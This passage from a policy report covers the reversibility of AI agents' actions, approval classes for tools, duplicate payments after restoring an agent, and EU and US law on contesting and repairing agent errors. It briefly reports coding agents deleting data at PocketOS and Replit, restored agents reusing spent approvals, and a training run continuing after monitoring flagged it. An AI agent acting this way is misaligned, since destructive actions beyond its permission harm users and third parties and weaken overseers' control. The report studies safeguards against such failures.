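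They found a stranger failure in Git, a system that stores successive versions of a program's code. A colleague had saved a newer version after the agent, so a command that removes the latest version, meant to undo the agent's change, removed the colleague's contribution and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. Checking that the latest version was still the agent's prevented the error, but left the agent's change in place until someone dealt with it.

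In these tests, the files were short and the writers worked one after another. A busy delivery database would be harder to repair safely because its records change during the restoration.

### Wrong labels

A reversibility class is useful only if it is correct, and the same action can be reversible in one place and permanent in another. A single class for "close tab", for example, would be wrong for some users. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. Reopening them restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

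Under MCP, developers can label their tools, for example as read-only or able to destroy data. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the developers' labels into their own classes, the results differed from the labels they had assigned themselves for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of those 118, the developers' labels would have let the agent act without approval where Waghmare and Sufi's required it.

Waghmare and Sufi's labels are uncertain too. One of them re-rated 148 tools with suggestions from an AI model, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones. The new ratings put 67 tools in a class that is harder to reverse. This wasn't an independent check, so it can't show which rating was right. Many of the disagreements were about what to count, such as whether outsiders might see a change or who could repair it.

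If an action is wrongly labelled permanent, someone has to approve it unnecessarily, but if it is wrongly labelled reversible, the agent may take it without approval, and there may be no backup. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat an unknown tool as R4, and they allow a lower class based on a saved copy only if the system confirms the copy before the agent acts.

### Restored agents that pay twice

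Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Suppose the travel agent pays the $850 and then crashes, and a program restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. The travel site treats the second payment as a new and valid order.

Ding and colleagues describe research on this problem that found a restored agent can also reuse permission it has already used up, so a manager's approval for one payment could cover two. The remedy is to record outside actions in a log that the restoration doesn't affect. If the agent asks to make the same payment again, the system finds the earlier payment in the log and returns the original receipt without contacting the site.

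Sellers can help prevent duplicate orders by accepting a unique number with each order and refusing a second order with the same number. But the software around the agent has to keep that number through the restoration, because the seller can't recognise the repeat if the agent retries with a new number.

### Whether easy undo encourages riskier delegation

People may take more risks if they expect that they can repair the damage. A manager who knows that every file has a backup might give an agent wider permissions or stop reading its plans. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy deliberately allows some of this extra risk by letting agents take restorable actions first and tell someone afterwards.

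More delegation isn't necessarily a bad result. Suppose undo removes a share r of the harm from each mistake, and the firm delegates so much more that it makes k times as many mistakes. Total harm increases only if

k × (1 − r) > 1.

If undo removes 90% of the harm of each mistake, the firm is worse off with undo only if it makes more than ten times as many mistakes as it would without it. If undo removes half the harm, that threshold falls to twice as many.

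A firm will probably judge r by its own losses. Once the wholesaler had its records back, it might give its agents more freedom, and each further mistake would add to the grocers' losses. Making actions easy to undo is therefore most likely to encourage firms to delegate too much when other people bear the harm that remains.

None of the experiments by Zhai, Kang, Yu, Waghmare and their colleagues tests this, because nobody in them decides how much to delegate. The nearest evidence comes from Waghmare and Sufi, who replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked 1,895 times. The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests in that set-up, but the replay can't show whether people would have read the requests less carefully.

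In a direct test, researchers could give two groups of users the same agent and tell only one group that they can restore their files. The researchers would then compare the permissions each group grants and how many planted mistakes it approves. Some of the mistakes should cause a simulated customer losses that restoring files can't repair, to test whether users become careless about those mistakes too.

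## Legal analysis: rights to contest and duties to repair

A firm that restores its own files may still leave a customer with a loss, and the law decides whether the firm must remedy it. The outcome depends on who must keep records of an agent's actions, who may dispute them, who must undo them and how quickly. In late 2026, the European Union and the United States mostly settle these questions through laws on product safety, personal data, electronic contracts and bank payments. A victim's rights therefore depend more on the kind of task the agent was doing than on how much damage it did.

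### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define an agent, although an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure.

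*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires deployers, the firms that use such systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a deployer has reason to think the system may pose a risk even in normal use, it must suspend that use and tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". It must report serious incidents "immediately".

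Six months of logs would have been enough for the wholesaler, whose customers ran short of stock within a week. The bigger limitation is that deployers need to keep only the logs they control, and a cloud provider or another company may hold the rest. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs also leave out much of what an investigator needs. These logs record inputs, outputs and tool calls, but many serious failures begin with unclear roles, a poor handover or oversight that nobody exercised.

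*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives some affected people a right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to reconsider the decision. Under Article 85, anyone may also complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but doesn't have to give the complainant a binding answer.

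Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. The Act doesn't require anyone to restore a lost record or compensate a customer.

Most of these duties aren't yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties in Chapter III. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, which the amendment didn't postpone. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

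Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On that view, once the duties apply, a firm could not lawfully use such an agent to screen job applicants, but it could still use the same agent to manage delivery records.

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm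 must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The firm normally has a month to respond under another article, and Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision's effects in the meantime. The human reviewer may uphold the decision.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies these rules to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which tells organisations to consider whether an agent's actions count as Article 22 decisions, whether those actions are reversible and whether there is a way to revoke them. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* notes that using an agent doesn't automatically bring an operation under Article 22. But Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* reports that the AEPD wants firms to assess actions that affect people indirectly, through later processes, and to pay particular attention to irreversible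 actions such as deleting data or sending messages.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender drew strongly on it. An AI agent's shortlist of job applicants might also count as a decision if a manager draws strongly on it.

Most ordinary work by agents falls outside both laws.

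| Agent's action | High-risk use under the AI Act | Right to contest under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a job applicant | Yes | Yes, if no person took a real part |
| Refuses an individual a loan | Yes | Yes, if no person took a real part |
| Refuses a €30 refund | No | Probably not, because the effect is small |
| Deletes a car rental firm's database | No | No, because it makes no decision about a person |
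| Merges a wholesaler's delivery records | No | No, because the records aren't about people |
| Orders the wrong goods for a company | No | No, because the right belongs to individuals |

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories and find a similar divide. They classify recruitment and healthcare agents as high-risk outright. Agents for customer service, finance, research and IT operations are high-risk only in particular uses, such as when an accounting agent assesses creditworthiness. They list no high-risk use for coding agents, such as those that deleted data at PocketOS and Replit, or for sales agents and personal assistants. They do list other duties for these three categories, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

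Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gaps. The accidental loss of personal data can count as a breach, which a firm must normally report to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it. A firm that corrects inaccurate personal data must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Few legal duties require firms to notify those who received an error. Under a similar rule for business records, the grocers in the wholesaler example would have learned by Wednesday that their figures were wrong if the wholesaler had found the fault on Tuesday.

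### Orders and payments in the United States

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent broadly, as an automated means of acting or responding without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or the terms. The drafters' commentary anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to fit them into the definition.

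Section 10 of the Act lets an individual cancel an order containing an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she discovers the error, she must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have benefited from them. Someone who typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page could use this rule.

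The rule doesn't cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent. Under the commentary, that is a system error, governed by the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If they had, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. Trading partners could therefore create a right to undo agents' mistakes by agreeing on such a procedure in advance.

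Payment law has firmer deadlines. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised transfer, or usually up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. This comes close to full contestation, because the consumer can get her money back before the bank finishes investigating.

These rules probably don't protect someone whose own agent overspends. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a consumer who lends her bank card to a friend bears the loss if the friend spends more than she allowed, unless she had told the bank that the friend no longer had permission. A court could treat an agent like the friend. It could also treat the agent as a tool and the payment as the consumer's own act, which would leave her with the same loss. The regulation covers only consumer accounts, so businesses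 can't use it.

| Law | Who must keep records | Who may dispute | Who must undo | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Deployer, for at least six months | Affected person, who can get an explanation | Nobody, though the provider must correct the system | "Immediately" for reporting serious incidents |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Firm, so far as it needs them to show that it complied | Individual | Firm, if the review succeeds | Normally one month to respond |
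| Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | No special duty | Individual who made the error | Both sides, by returning goods and money | Individual must act promptly |
| Regulation E | Bank, for two years | Consumer | Bank | Ten business days, or 45 days with a provisional refund |

### State audit rules, a White House accord and official guidance

California's privacy regulations require businesses to complete annual cybersecurity audits if their handling of personal data poses a significant risk. The first reports are due in April 2028. These audits examine how a business protects data, so they wouldn't establish whether an agent had the authority to make a particular deletion. From January 2027, the regulations also cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business must let people opt out of many of these decisions, or let them appeal to a human reviewer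 with the authority to overturn the result.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that develop the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require them to hire any. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI. A rejected applicant can bring a claim under the amendment, but it doesn't require employers to audit their systems.

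On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and external auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so someone harmed by an agent cannot use it to bring a claim against the companies.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its media and technology regulator published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises firms to restrict an agent's access in advance, make particular people accountable and require approval for actions such as permanent deletions and payments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has consulted on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. Neither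 Singapore's framework nor NIST's work gives outsiders a right to complain. Guidance like Singapore's may still affect lawsuits, because a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care can compare its conduct with published advice.

### A dispute over 400 towels

Suppose an American hotel tells its purchasing agent to buy 400 plain bath towels. The agent misreads the catalogue and orders 400 beach towels with the hotel's name woven into them, at $18 each, or $7,200 in total. The seller's agent accepts within two seconds and orders the towels from a mill for $5,000. The mill will spend $4,000 to make them. At noon, the hotel's manager reads the confirmation and cancels. By then the mill has spent $2,000 of that on towels nobody else will buy.

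A court would probably reject an argument by the hotel that it never agreed to buy beach towels. Under the Electronic Transactions Act, the two agents could form a contract without any person reading it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the court would probably regard the order as the hotel's own.

Mistake is a better defence, although the hotel can't rely on section 10 because its agent made the error. Under the general law, a party can cancel a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake is serious and that party didn't bear the risk of it. The hotel would also have to show that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A salesperson who had sold plain towels to this hotel for ten years might have called before ordering from the mill.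 The seller's database contained the same history, but nobody had looked at it. American law has not settled whether information in a database gives its owner "reason to know" when only software handled the order. A court might also decide that a firm accepts the risk of such errors when it lets an agent place orders unsupervised.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had broken its contract by reversing trades. After a fault on the exchange, a trader's program had sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. Even a quick rollback can therefore be unlawful if the contract doesn't allow it. To decide whether the trader had known of the other side's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, because the program could do only what he had programmed it to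 do. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent, which decides what order to place after it receives a goal.

If the mistake defence fails, the seller can claim its lost profit of $2,200 plus whatever it owes the mill. The mill can claim its spending so far plus its own lost profit of $1,000. The amounts depend on when the cancellation reaches the mill.

| Cancellation reaches the mill | Mill's claim against the seller | Seller's claim against the hotel |
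|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | $1,000 | $3,200 |
| At noon, after $2,000 of work | $3,000 | $5,200 |
| After the towels are finished | $5,000 | $7,200 |

The hotel has no contract with the mill, so it can only tell the seller, who must pass the message on. Under American sales law, the seller must act reasonably once it knows of the cancellation. If the seller's agent ignored the message and let the mill finish, the seller would probably have to bear the extra $2,000.

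The mill can claim $3,000 from the seller whatever happened between the seller and the hotel. But if the seller goes bankrupt, the mill probably can't claim from the hotel instead, because American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. If the hotel proves mistake, the seller would still owe the mill $3,000, and would bear that loss itself unless the court made the hotel cover the seller's expenses as a condition of cancelling the contract.

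The hotel could also try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent, but supply contracts commonly limit liability for this kind of loss. Smith notes in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the revised EU Product Liability Directive introduces strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026, which means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. However, the directive compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so the hotel couldn't use it to recover the price of the towels.

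Proving any of this requires records that no law obliges the parties to create. The hotel may have the text that shows how its agent misread the catalogue, while the seller may have a record of whether its own agent detected anything odd. American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but the agents' conversations may have disappeared by then. Each side may also have to sue to obtain the other's records, which could easily cost more than $7,200.

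A consumer in the EU could cancel an ordinary online order much more easily. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, she can withdraw from most such purchases within 14 days, without giving a reason, and get a refund. Nobody has to establish whether she or her agent made the mistake. The right doesn't cover goods made to the buyer's specifications, so even a consumer couldn't use it to return towels personalised with her name.

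### Whether liability needs a traceable chain

The hotel, the seller and the mill each know whom they dealt with. An article published by Social Europe argues that agents will often cause harm without leaving such a traceable chain of dealings. Liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a resulting harm. But one agent may act, a second respond and a third change the environment, and thousands of later interactions may amplify the result. The article compares this to a financial crisis, in which individually reasonable decisions combine into an outcome nobody intended. The user, the deployer, the model's developer and the designer of its reward system could then each blame the others.

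Mohanty (2026), who interviewed experts from technology companies and research organisations for *Governing AI Agents: Cascading Risks, Coordinated Action*, also finds no settled way to divide liability among these parties. He lists cross-border disputes as another unresolved problem. If the mill in the towel example were in another country, the parties might first have to argue about which country's courts and law applied.

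However, the law can hold a deployer responsible without tracing every step the agent took. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, in the AEPD's view, data processing remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of that processing. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded about C$650 in damages without having to determine why the chatbot made the error.

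The European version of this rule, in the GDPR, places responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process data. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the difficulty that an agent may make some of those decisions itself. The AEPD's guidance suggests an answer, since it treats the agent's level of autonomy as a design decision by the organisation. A firm can therefore be held responsible for deciding to let its agent choose how to process data.

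Contracts can simplify matters further. The grocers could rely on the wholesaler's promise of ninety days of detail without tracing the nightly job to a subagent. They would still have to show that the wholesaler could have foreseen the empty shelves, and a clause limiting its liability might reduce what they recover.

The Social Europe argument is stronger when the victim can't identify the deployer or when several deployers contributed to the harm. Agent identification would help with the first problem. For the second, courts have sometimes divided a loss without proof of who caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken couldn't tell which manufacturer had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed her to claim from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Courts could divide losses among deployers by their share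 of agent activity. But the manufacturers had all made the same drug, whereas some deployers control their agents much better than others, so a careful firm would have to pay for harm caused by a careless one.

Even when it is clear who must pay, compensation may come slowly. The Air Canada customer booked the flight in November 2022 and won the case in February 2024.

### Faster appeals, reports and supervision

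The building industry has a quicker procedure. Under a 1996 British law, either party to most construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and both sides must comply unless a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement changes the result. Construction firms use the procedure widely, which is some evidence that businesses can work with quick, provisional rulings. But the parties to a construction dispute have a contract and know each other's identity, and 28 days is still too long for many errors by agents.

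Trading partners could adapt this for agents by agreeing on a standing appeal channel before any dispute arises. A complaint would require both sides to preserve their logs and pause the disputed work while an adjudicator considered the case. In the towel example, the hotel's complaint at noon would have stopped the mill at once, when it could still have avoided $2,000 of its costs.

The danger is that firms would use the channel to delay orders they merely regretted. Suppose an unjustified pause costs the mill $200 and a justified one saves $2,000. If a share p of complaints is justified, pausing pays on average when

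2,000p > 200(1 − p),

which holds if more than about one complaint in eleven is justified. Making unsuccessful complainants pay for the delay would discourage the rest.

Such a channel protects only those who agreed to it. The grocers' suppliers, who had no contract with the wholesaler, would need legislation to give them a right to contest decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model, because it lets users of online platforms take content disputes to certified outside bodies. But these bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions don't bind the platform. An appeal system would also have to apply a ruling to similar cases, which the Robodebt appeals failed to do.

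Mohanty recommends incident reporting and independent verification of developers' and deployers' safety commitments. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a problem is discovered. In the Medicare case, discovery took 54 days and notification took 84. A 72-hour rule would have reduced the 84 days to 57, but only if it required OpenAI to tell the victim as well as a regulator.

Continuous supervision is also meant to reduce the earlier delay. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that manual checks and periodic reviews can't keep pace with agents. They want regulators to move from occasional enforcement after the event to continuous oversight supported by technology. They also warn that adding automated controllers could leave people with less control. They therefore want people to lead audits and to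 record each agent's objectives, so that its actions can be traced to whoever set those objectives. Their article is an opinion piece and includes no trial of these ideas.

Monitoring agents live is also of limited use without the power to stop them quickly. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's training runs continued for hours after the company's own monitoring had flagged it. A public supervisor that needed a court order would probably take much longer to stop an agent. If lawmakers let the supervisor suspend an agent immediately, they would also have to give the deployer a quick appeal, because suspending an agent by mistake could interrupt deliveries or payments to people who had nothing to do with the alarm.
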